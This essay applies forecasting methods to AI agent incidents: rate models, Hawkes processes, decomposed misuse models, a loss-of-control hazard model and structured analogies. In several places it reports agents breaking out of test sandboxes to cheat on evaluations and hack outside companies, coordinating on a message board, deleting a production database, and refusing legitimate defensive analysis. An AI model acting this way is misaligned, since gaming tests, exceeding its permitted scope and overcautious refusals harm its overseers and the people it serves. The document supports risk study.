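*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows three partial remedies for some of these problems from epidemiology. It divides incident counts by a measure of use, corrects recent counts for late reports, and uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. If 60% of incidents usually become public within three months, for example, a recent quarter with 12 known incidents probably had about 20. The search data are harder to use for agent cyber incidents. The Hugging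 Face break-in caused much of the attention that followed it, so a model that discounts incidents when attention is high could discount real ones.

The regression is most useful for predicting how many cases the database's editors will have to process, and perhaps how many similar reports a regulator will receive. It is of little use for predicting how often agents will break into computers.

### When one incident makes the next more likely

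Adding a trend to a Poisson model doesn't remove the assumption that incidents leave each other's chances unchanged. A *Hawkes process* does remove it. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while, and the effect then fades:

rate at time t = μ + sum over past incidents of α × e^(−β × time since that incident)

Here μ is the background rate, α is the jump after each incident and β sets how fast the jump fades. Suppose an agent has a background rate of 0.1 errors an hour, each error adds 0.3 an hour, and β is 0.5. The rate jumps to 0.4 after an isolated error and falls to about 0.21 two hours later. Each error leads directly to α/β = 0.6 further errors on average. Those errors lead to others, so one background error produces a chain of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 errors on average, counting itself. If α/β reached 1, the model would predict runaway growth.

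In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of memory improves predictions. They labelled the errors that coding agents made in 163 sessions on five software projects. They then fitted a Hawkes model to some of the sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The comparison model had the same information about the project and the age of the session but ignored earlier errors.

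The Hawkes model scored 10.0 *nats* (a unit of logarithmic score) higher than the comparison model at predicting timing, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. That averages about 0.19 nats for each of the 52 incidents, roughly equivalent to giving each one 21% more probability. The gain was 15.3 nats when the model also predicted the type of error. On a second dataset, with 9,017 decisions by agents and 270 failures, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions. That dataset had no timestamps, so the model predicted only whether each decision would fail.

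This is decent evidence that past errors help to predict later ones within a session. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because the sessions were a selected set, the labels are provisional, and they had tried other versions of the model before the larger test. The intervals don't account for any of this. The result also doesn't show that one error causes the next. A hard task would produce a run of errors even if none of them influenced the others, and the comparison model had no direct measure of difficulty.

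The incidents were small. In one session, an agent looked for a file in the wrong place even though an earlier search had shown where it was. Later it inspected code that contained a setup step, then reported that the step was missing. Logs record such errors to the minute, and the researchers could also see the quiet periods between them.

There is far less public data on agent cyber incidents. The record contains perhaps half a dozen separate causes, and even the simple Hawkes model above has three parameters to estimate. Many of the public dates also show when incidents were disclosed, not when they happened. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and Anthropic made its own announcement nine days later. A Hawkes model fitted to those dates would wrongly imply that an incident at OpenAI raises the chance of one at Anthropic, when OpenAI's announcement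 only prompted a search for earlier incidents.

A serious incident can also make the next one *less* likely. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations after finding its break-ins, and AISI tightened its controls. A standard Hawkes model can't represent this, because in it each incident can only raise the predicted rate. A forecaster could let incidents lower the rate too, but would then have to estimate both effects from the same few cases.

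The method suits a lab monitoring its own agents. If one forbidden action predicts more within the hour, staff can stop the run or check it more closely. This works only if someone notices the first incident promptly. Yan and colleagues assume that someone does in their model of supervision, but at OpenAI, weeks passed between the first signs of the message board and the full investigation.

### Splitting an attack into parts

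Misuse might look easier to forecast in pieces. Nobody has seen enough AI-run ransomware campaigns to calculate a rate, but there is some evidence about how many ransomware groups exist, how often they attack and how much their victims lose. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for the organisation SaferAI. They worked in six steps:

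1. They chose nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, from amateur phishing to espionage by a highly capable state.
2. They described each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. They estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
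4. They picked two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure AI capability.
5. They asked how each factor would change if AI could solve exercises up to a certain difficulty.
6. They simulated the whole attack many times, drawing values from the estimators' stated ranges.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected damage per year. With 100 attackers making ten attempts each, a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, that is $10 million. If AI raised every factor by half, the damage would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and small errors in the factors compound in the same way.

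A *Bayesian network* connects the pieces. It is a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. Here, the hardest exercise that AI can solve feeds into the four factors, and the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same tool for deciding when a model's cyber risk has become intolerable, with phishing as its example. Forecasters can update one link without rebuilding the whole network, which is useful when evidence arrives piecemeal.

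The numbers in step 3 come from threat reports, law-enforcement data and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. The numbers in step 5 are expert judgements. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess and a range for each question, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then answered again. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five difficulty levels. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently overlooking the figure provided.

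For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they also had human estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times larger. In two scenarios, the model's estimates implied that AI available in late 2025 reduced the risk. They attribute this partly to the model giving narrower ranges than the original data, which excluded the most expensive outcomes, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

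### GovAI's estimate for a $10 billion worm

Halstead and Righetti, whose base rate for worms rested on two attacks, also built a simpler model for GovAI. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply *capability* (the probability that the class could launch a data-damaging worm) by *willingness* (the probability that at least one member would launch it if able). If p₁ to p₅ are the results, the probability of at least one attack in a year is

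1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With only two classes, at 10% and 20%, this would give 28%. Multiplying that probability by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti stop at the first attack because it could either inspire copycats or prompt better security, and they had no good way to model which.

They made their own estimates and surveyed two other groups, cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with high scores in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The groups' median answers on willingness show how much depends on judgement:

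| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees that if individuals were capable of such an attack, somebody would probably carry one out, because there are so many hackers in the world. If the attack required a team of ten, estimates of the annual probability that a capable team would carry one out range from 4% to 90%. With a 10% chance that such teams were capable, they would add between 0.4 and 9 percentage points to the annual risk, depending on which estimate the forecaster used.

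There are too few historical cases to settle the disagreement. For the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti point to one case in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives a rate of about 4% a year, with an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 19%. Splitting the risk into parts therefore still leaves one part to be estimated from a single event.

The survey was a pilot. Of 33 people invited, 21 answered the first wave in July and August 2025 (13 superforecasters and eight experts), and 17 answered the second in December and January (13 and four). Respondents received an average of roughly $700 for their time and a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

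For the main question, respondents had to imagine a study finding that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to do the hardest part of building a worm in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that the AI had no safeguards and that anyone could download it. Under those conditions, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. These figures were 3.5 times and three times as high as those without further AI progress, which would be about 12% and 5%.

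The 41% applies only if the condition holds, so it is not an unconditional forecast for 2026. Someone who thought the condition 20% likely, and used the lower figures if it failed, would get about 18% from the experts' numbers and 7% from the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti did not think the condition had been met when they published, because no version of Anthropic's Mythos model without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available. A year without such a worm would therefore be weak evidence about whether 41% or 15% was the better estimate.

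The respondents' answers also don't fit together well. Their probabilities of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress imply expected losses of about $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. When asked directly about losses from all data-damaging worms, the experts gave about $15 billion and the superforecasters about $10 billion. Smaller worms could explain some of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to dominate total damage and find the direct answers implausible. I trust the threefold increase more than any of the dollar figures, because a respondent who is too pessimistic both with and without further AI progress can still get the ratio about right.

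The table separates the evidence from the judgement in both models.

| Input | Murray and colleagues | Halstead and Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Threat reports and past cases, with an expert's corrections | Counts of past worms, with the researchers' and respondents' judgement |
| Chance of success | The same mix, with little public data on failed attacks | Case studies and judgement |
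| Damage | Published losses, with an expert's corrections | $1 billion to $150 billion, from past losses and an insurer's scenarios |
| Effect of AI | Judgement of nine experts in one scenario and a language model in eight | Judgement of the researchers and 17 to 21 respondents per wave |
| Better defences in response to AI | Not in the model | Not in the model |

Forecasters most need to know the effect of AI, and that row is based entirely on judgement. The models are still useful for finding out where people disagree. Anyone who wants to narrow GovAI's range can focus on what teams of ten hackers want and doesn't need to study hobbyists.

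Neither model covers the testing incidents that make up most of the record, because both start with a person who wants to attack. Both also predict zero incidents for any kind of attack that nobody has tried before, because they multiply the number of past attempts by the effect of AI.

### What the incident reports leave out

A model of testing incidents would have to start with the agent's run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a series of attempts. After each attempt, the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, or "escape" by causing an effect outside its permitted scope. Otherwise it tries again until it runs out of attempts. The chance of an escape on a given attempt is

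e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Training might lower a, while cutting off the internet lowers b.

The chance of stopping matters as much as the chance of escaping. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt at an impossible task and never stops, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If it also has a 4% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, that chance falls to 20% and stays there however long the run continues. To keep the risk below 5%, a lab would have to limit this second agent to five attempts. The calculation assumes that the chances stay constant, which would not be true of an agent that learns from failed attempts.

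Bouke then checked whether published sources contain the numbers such a model needs, using 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. The incidents include attempts and two experiments whose effects stayed inside the sandbox, so the 22 are not a count of break-ins. Only one of the incidents happened in deployment, when a coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025.

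Nine of the 22 reports leave unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Five don't mention whether the agent tried to stop. Nineteen involve an open route to the internet, but the reports don't give the number of out-of-scope attempts that the environment blocked. Without that number, nobody can tell whether an agent made many out-of-scope attempts that were mostly blocked or a few that mostly succeeded.

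A simple record of outcomes can miss an agent's attempts to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behind Anthropic's January incident tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, yet its stopping rate would be zero in a log containing only completed stops.

None of the 102 evaluations reports every field needed to estimate the full process. Eighty-seven record out-of-scope effects or broken task rules, but only 26 treat safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 do both. Seventy-nine count running out of attempts as an ordinary failure. The evaluations use 17 different units for an "attempt", from a single tool call to a minute of clock time.

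OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is a strong reason to expect more trouble from evaluations that contain impossible tasks, though it doesn't give the chance of a break-in per run.

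The audit has its own weaknesses, since one person did the first extraction and the questions follow from that person's model. When a second reader checked the incident reports, the two agreed in 86% of cases on whether the agents had coordinated, but in only 55% on whether the task was feasible. Most of the feasibility disagreements were between a definite answer and "unknown", which suggests that the reports are vague. The main finding is more reliable, because no evaluation had all the necessary data even under the most generous reading of the unclear answers.

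### The data a rate model needs

For testing incidents, labs already hold most of the missing information. A useful release would cover:

- every run in a defined set, including the uneventful ones, with the model, the hours worked and whether a route to the internet was open
- how each attempt ended, with separate entries for blocked attempts, successful ones and efforts to stop
- the dates on which each incident happened, came to the developer's attention and became public
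- any fault, instructions or communication channel that several incidents shared
- the size and method of every search for past incidents, including searches that found nothing

Forecasters could use the dates to correct recent counts for delays in detection and disclosure. In the Australian portal case, for example, OpenAI detected the June intrusion after 54 days, and the public learned of it 44 days later. A few dozen such delays would be enough for a rough correction.

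Incident rates for ordinary use also require a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours that agents work with live passwords. For misuse, AI companies could at least report how many attempted operations they detected on their services and how much their detection has changed since the last report.

Even with good records, testing the model would require more independent incidents than anyone has now. A forecaster would need about 25 independent incidents in the first year and 49 in the second to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a doubling from a constant rate at the usual 5% significance level. Blocked attempts could reach those numbers much sooner than break-ins, but they can substitute for break-ins only if the two rise and fall together.

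A model's developers should publish each forecast before the period it covers begins, then compare its accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as repeating last year's rate. If the model isn't more accurate than the alternative over several periods, its added complexity isn't improving the forecasts.

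## Deciding whether analogues are the better basis

When neither a count nor a model gives a usable rate, a forecaster can base a qualitative forecast on historical analogues, such as earlier computer worms or industrial accidents. The arguments for this are that analogues add evidence to a tiny record, show how such events start and stop, suit decisions that depend on what kind of event comes next, and avoid figures that look better supported than they are. None of these arguments applies in every case, and the one about avoiding figures is weaker than it seems.

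### More cases, but less similar ones

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often the victim of an agent's break-in notices it without being told. There are five independent cases to go on, plus 50 ordinary hacking cases from earlier years. Suppose also that the true share is 40% for agents and 55% for ordinary hackers. An estimate from the five cases will typically miss by about 22 percentage points, purely by chance. The 50 older cases have a random error of only 7 points, but they add a *bias* of 15 points, because they measure something slightly different. The two errors combine as

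typical error = √(bias² + random error²)

which gives about 17 points, so the analogues win. They would lose to a record of nine agent cases. They would also lose to the five cases if the bias were 25 points.

Some evidence from forecasting research fits this pattern. *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a laboratory study in which 77 people and two statistical models predicted how long groups would take to assemble a construction toy. The people did better than the models after seeing two or four trials, about equally well after six, and worse after eight. Armstrong also counted 27 studies with few data. Human judgement was more accurate than statistics in 17 of them, equally accurate in three and less accurate in seven. But those studies covered situations where people expected little change, and they tested judgement in general, not analogues. Armstrong warns that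 relevant analogies are hard to find when large changes are coming, which is a problem for forecasting AI.

The example also gives the bias, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. One rough check is to group the analogues by cause, such as worms, criminals and careless employees, and compare the share of break-ins that victims noticed in each group. If the share is about half in every group, the choice of group hardly matters. If it ranges from 20% to 80%, the bias could easily be larger than the random error it replaces.

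A more common complaint is that forecasters pick convenient cases. Someone who expects disaster can choose NotPetya, while someone who expects a false alarm can choose the millennium bug. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), a guide for business executives, warns that people naturally fixate on the case that best supports what they already want to do.

That complaint is fair, but it also applies to base rates. In GovAI's worm record, starting the count one year later reduced the base rate to zero. With either method, the forecaster should write down the selection rule before looking at the outcomes.

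### Inside and outside views

The standard terms for this problem come from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster taking the *inside view* works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events, while one taking the *outside view* looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to treat their own problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

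Kahneman once worked with a small team on a school curriculum in decision making. He asked each member to predict how many months they needed to finish a proposal, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. He then asked a colleague who knew of similar projects how those had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, he later called the accuracy of the outside view (the forecast based on similar projects) "surely a fluke" in this case and said it should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

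A single favourite analogue isn't an outside view, even though it comes from history, because one case can't show how often similar cases ended differently. A forecaster who says "This is the Morris worm again" is using one story to predict what happens next, and probably chose that worm because the story fitted.

The US Environmental Protection Agency made this mistake when it considered a proposed oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. According to Armstrong, it used one British port, Milford Haven, to estimate the risk of tanker spills and ignored worldwide figures. He recommends rating how similar each port is to Eastport without knowing its spill record, and only then looking at spills in the most similar ports.

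Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class of analogies performed better for private-equity investments than a few analogies that the decision maker knew well. In a second test, on film revenues, a forecast that weighted earlier films by similarity beat regression models. Courtney and colleagues describe a test of this kind in which ordinary filmgoers used short summaries to rate how similar 19 new films were to older ones. On average, the resulting forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression.

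Films and investments leave long records of comparable cases, so these results may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. But collecting enough cases can be quick. McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* says Colonel Kalev Sepp found 53 cases in 72 hours to help rethink American strategy in Iraq, "with temporary success".

An outside view built from 53 cases is still a kind of base rate, because the forecaster counts how many ended each way. Choosing between a rate and analogues is therefore partly a choice between a narrow reference class and a wide one. Analogues also provide what a count leaves out, especially the causes and the sequence of events.

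### What made it possible, and what stopped it

A count of billion-dollar worms includes WannaCry and NotPetya but leaves out most of what is known about them. Halstead and Righetti treat the 2017 leak of the exploits behind both worms as an unusual natural experiment. The attacks followed the leak so closely that a lack of powerful exploits had probably been the main obstacle until then. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry's code halted that attack after seven hours. NotPetya did severe harm around the world even though its makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of these attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. A forecaster who knows these details will watch for AI tools that let more people make such exploits, and won't assume that an accidental kill switch will limit the next attack.

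Causes also matter when two incidents look alike. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke out to cheat on a test, using a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. Anthropic's agents used a connection that somebody had left open, and Anthropic found no sign that they were trying to cheat. Checking the network settings before each test would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's. If the labs fix only those settings, the next escape is more likely to resemble OpenAI's.

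But explanations are easy to produce after an incident. In the Los Angeles Times article *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, blamed competitive pressure for poor test environments. Anthropic leaned towards an operational failure in July and blamed its models' recklessness in September. These explanations lead to different forecasts. Incidents caused by competitive pressure should continue as long as the pressure does, while those caused by bad settings should stop once the settings are fixed. Recklessness in the models would carry over to their use in offices. People also use causal stories when they take the inside view, so these explanations can make a forecaster overconfident.

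Courtney and colleagues suggest testing whether someone understands the causes well enough to rely on them by asking if they can confidently state "if-then" rules. One such rule would be "If labs disconnect their test machines from the internet, agents under test will stop breaking into outside companies." The main advantage of such a rule over an explanation that fits any outcome is that the rule could turn out false. A forecaster who can't confidently state one should rely on how often each outcome occurred among the analogues and treat the mechanism as a guess.

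### When the decision depends on what comes next

A forecast can be accurate and still leave out what planners need to know. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, Tim Harford retold a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not think seriously about what form that power would take. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate without helping them foresee laptops and games consoles.

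A security agency that expects ten agent incidents a year still has to decide whether to hire people who can inspect AI labs or people who can help small businesses clean up after their own agents. According to BTPM, when Hugging Face was broken into, it first tried to use Anthropic's Claude models in its defence, but they refused because their safety filters treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then turned to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. A yearly rate would not have revealed this problem, but other companies can prepare for it now by checking which models will help their defenders.

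Still, many decisions need a number. An insurer can't set a premium from a sequence of events. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind SaferAI's nine misuse models, uses this example to argue for numerical limits on AI risk. Aviation can enforce such a rule partly because airlines count flight hours, and nobody has a comparable total for agents.

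Detailed sequences can also mislead, because each added step makes a story more vivid but less likely. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an agent will break into a hospital supplier, the supplier will fail to notice for a month, and a regulator will then ban such agents. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the sequence has a 34% chance. The forecaster should state the steps separately so that readers can see which one they doubt.

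### Guesses behind numbers and guesses behind words

The fourth argument is about honesty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reissued in October 2026. They argue that people trust probabilities because most come from some tested method, but that some may be "nothing more than guesses". In their view, a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. A reliable theory could also justify one, as it can for asteroid impacts, but none exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for policies that impose burdens on people who disagree.

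In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The project drew policy conclusions from these estimates, including the need for rules with enforcement. But catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so two experts who both answered "15%" may have had quite different events in mind.

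Only part of the critique applies to agent incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "being quantitative about forecasts is good" in general, and that the problem they describe is specific to existential risk. They place forecasts on a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events, with AI extinction far beyond. Agent incidents probably belong near the geopolitical end, where reference classes are poor but exist, because such incidents have already happened and forecasters can check whether they happen again.

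Vague words can also hide guesses. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this as good odds. Murray and colleagues make a related point about risk models. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't move, reviewers can see that something is wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove false, so the model's makers learn less from the outcome.

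In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when their probabilities are grouped into coarse categories. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each probability with the midpoint of a wider range, as if the forecaster had used a word or a confidence level, and recalculated the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The table gives the average increase in error.

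| Ranges used | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in US intelligence guidelines from 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, such as low, medium and high | 12% | 236% |
| Two, such as likely and unlikely | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. But the loss is real, and it matters most for rare events. If an event's true probability is 3%, rounding to the midpoint of one of three equal ranges turns it into 17% and raises the expected Brier score by 64%. An insurer who used the 17% would charge more than five times the right premium. With seven equal ranges, the 3% becomes 7% and the score rises by only 6%. The intelligence guidelines do better still, because they have a separate category for probabilities up to 5%.

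These results are strong evidence against using vague words, but weaker evidence against qualitative forecasts. Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts after they were made and did not ask anyone to forecast in words. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so the study can't show how much precision is useful in forecasts a year or two ahead. More importantly, it tested how finely people should *express* a probability, not whether they should *calculate* one from six incidents or judge it from comparable cases.

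Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up those two questions. A forecaster can reject a calculated rate and still give a probability, labelled as a judgement. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist and co-author of the study, accepted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real". But she said that expressing geopolitical forecasts in words or on overly coarse scales makes them less accurate.

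A qualitative forecast can still be specific enough to test. "Agents may soon cause significantly worse incidents" is too vague, because almost any outcome would fit it. A testable forecast is "By the end of 2027, an agent under test will probably (60 to 80%) break into another outside organisation, most likely through a connection that the testers didn't know was open." It uses no calculated rate, but events can prove it wrong about whether the break-in happens and how.

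GovAI's worm survey illustrates why explicit estimates are worth the effort. The median expert expected AI to let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers make worm-grade exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. By the time Halstead and Righetti published in 2026, both dates looked too late. If the respondents had written "not for some years", nobody could have learned much from the error. Halstead and Righetti describe their own figures as guides to the order of magnitude and regard explicit estimates as "a useful complement to qualitative judgment". That seems right, provided readers can tell which parts of an estimate are counts and which are guesses.

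### A table for choosing

Green and Armstrong (2012) advise forecasters with scarce data to impose structure on their judgement, for example through *structured analogies*, in which experts list and rate past cases and somebody else derives the forecast. This method did better than unaided expert opinion in the experiments in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. It is harder to decide when data are scarce enough to use it. The first question in Armstrong's own flow chart is whether there are enough objective data, while the first in Courtney and colleagues' chart is whether the decision maker understands what drives success. For agent incidents, the answer depends mostly on how many independent events there are, whether anyone knows the exposure, whether the process that produces incidents is stable, and what the decision requires.

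| Independent events | Exposure | Process | The decision requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About ten or more | Known | Stable | A number | Rate |
| About ten or more | Known | Changing | A number | Both: the rate as a start, analogues for the change |
| One to nine | At least partly known | Either | A number | Both: an interval, then analogues to narrow or shift it |
| Any number | Either | Either | The kind or order of events | Analogues, plus a rate for each kind if there are enough cases |
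| One to nine | Unknown | Either | A number | Analogues, with a judged probability |
| None | Known | Stable | A number | Both: an upper limit from the clean record, and analogues |
| None | Unknown or known | Changing | A number | Analogues, with a judged probability |

The cut-off of ten is a rule of thumb. The exact interval for ten events is narrow enough to plan staffing but too wide to price insurance. If nobody knows the exposure, the forecaster should use analogues to judge whether a count of ten or more will last.

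A forecaster using both the base rate and the analogues should find out why they differ before averaging them. If the rate implies one incident a year and the analogues imply ten, perhaps the analogues come from a time of weaker security, or the record misses most incidents. Armstrong recommends combining methods when each gives a useful forecast, so the forecaster should first check that both do.

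Sometimes there are no close analogues either. Courtney and colleagues suggest delaying the decision or running small experiments when the situation is changing fast. A company unsure about office agents could give them access to one unimportant system for three months before extending that access to the rest.

### Three questions

**Will another agent escape from a test environment within a year?** The record has perhaps four separate causes: the fault in Irregular's tests, the swarm behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's smaller escapes, which may have had one cause or more. Anthropic has published its number of runs, but most labs have not. Four events in a year give an exact interval of 1.1 to 10.2 a year, and even the lower end implies a 66% chance of at least one more. But testers have been tightening their controls since July. If this cut the rate from four a year to 0.4, the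 chance would fall to 33%. Under the table, this question therefore calls for both methods. The count shows that another escape was very likely under the old conditions, and analogues can help estimate how much safety measures usually achieve after an accident and how long they last.

**Will an agent accidentally cause a billion dollars of damage?** The question matters in practice because California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses $1 billion of economic harm as a threshold. There have been no such accidents, nobody knows the exposure, and the use of agents is growing. One year without an accident rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence, which is too weak a bound to be useful, so analogues are the better basis. WannaCry and NotPetya show how damage can spread that far, though people launched them on purpose. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers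 in July 2024 is closer in cause because it was an accident. An insurer will still need a probability, which should be a judgement with a wide range. Forecasting losses of $10 million and $100 million would also help. Harford notes that people can observe smaller losses, which may tell us something about the larger ones.

A yearly rate makes little sense for forecasting whether these incidents will change regulation, because it isn't clear what would count as an opportunity for change and governments can react in several ways. BTPM reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, then reached an agreement with the company two weeks later. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of both companies could open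 that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

For the next few weeks, this news is a better guide than any historical case. Over a year or two, analogues become more useful, because they can show how often inquiries into earlier accidents led to a fine or a new law, and how long that took. The forecaster can still attach a probability. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and Narayanan advises that panel despite his doubts about extinction forecasts. But the forecast needs careful wording, because a European investigation would enforce an existing law and so would not count as "a change in regulation".

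## Choosing and comparing historical cases

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed the structured analogies method to keep forecasters from settling on the first case that supports what they already expect. Experts supply and rate the cases, and someone else derives the forecast from them using a rule chosen in advance.

### The procedure

These steps follow *Structured analogies for forecasting*, but add the selection rule in step 2 and the separate ratings in step 4 to suit cyber incidents.

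1. **Describe the target.** An administrator writes a short, accurate account of the situation and lists the possible outcomes, with advice from neutral experts or from experts with opposing biases. The question might be "If an agent under test breaks into an outside organisation in 2027, who will notice first?" The possible answers are the victim, the lab or its testing partner, and somebody else.
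2. **Fix the selection rule.** Before anyone looks up how past cases ended, the administrator writes down which ones qualify, such as "break-ins since 2010 by software that exceeded its operator's instructions". A rule like "break-ins that went unnoticed for weeks" would half answer the question in advance.
3. **Collect cases separately.** At least five experts each list as many cases as they can, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
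4. **Rate similarity.** The experts write down how each case resembles the target and how it differs, then rate it from 0 to 10. For cyber incidents, they should first rate each feature that could affect the outcome, such as how fast the incident spread.
5. **Record the outcomes.** The experts match each case's outcome to one of the answers from step 1. It is better if a different person does this, so that knowing the outcome can't influence the ratings.
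6. **Derive the forecast.** The administrator applies the rule. Green and Armstrong took the case that each expert rated most similar and used its outcome as that expert's forecast.

In their study, one expert filled in a form about a hostile bid for a telecommunications company. The expert listed a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), each of which matched a different outcome. Under the rule, only the bank takeover counted, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

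If five experts each make one forecast and three predict that the victim will notice first, 60% is a reasonable starting probability. Green and Armstrong tested only whether each expert's forecast was right, not probabilities calculated this way.

### How well it works

They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising those that experts might have recognised. For each one, the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

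| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's proposal to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
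| Threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

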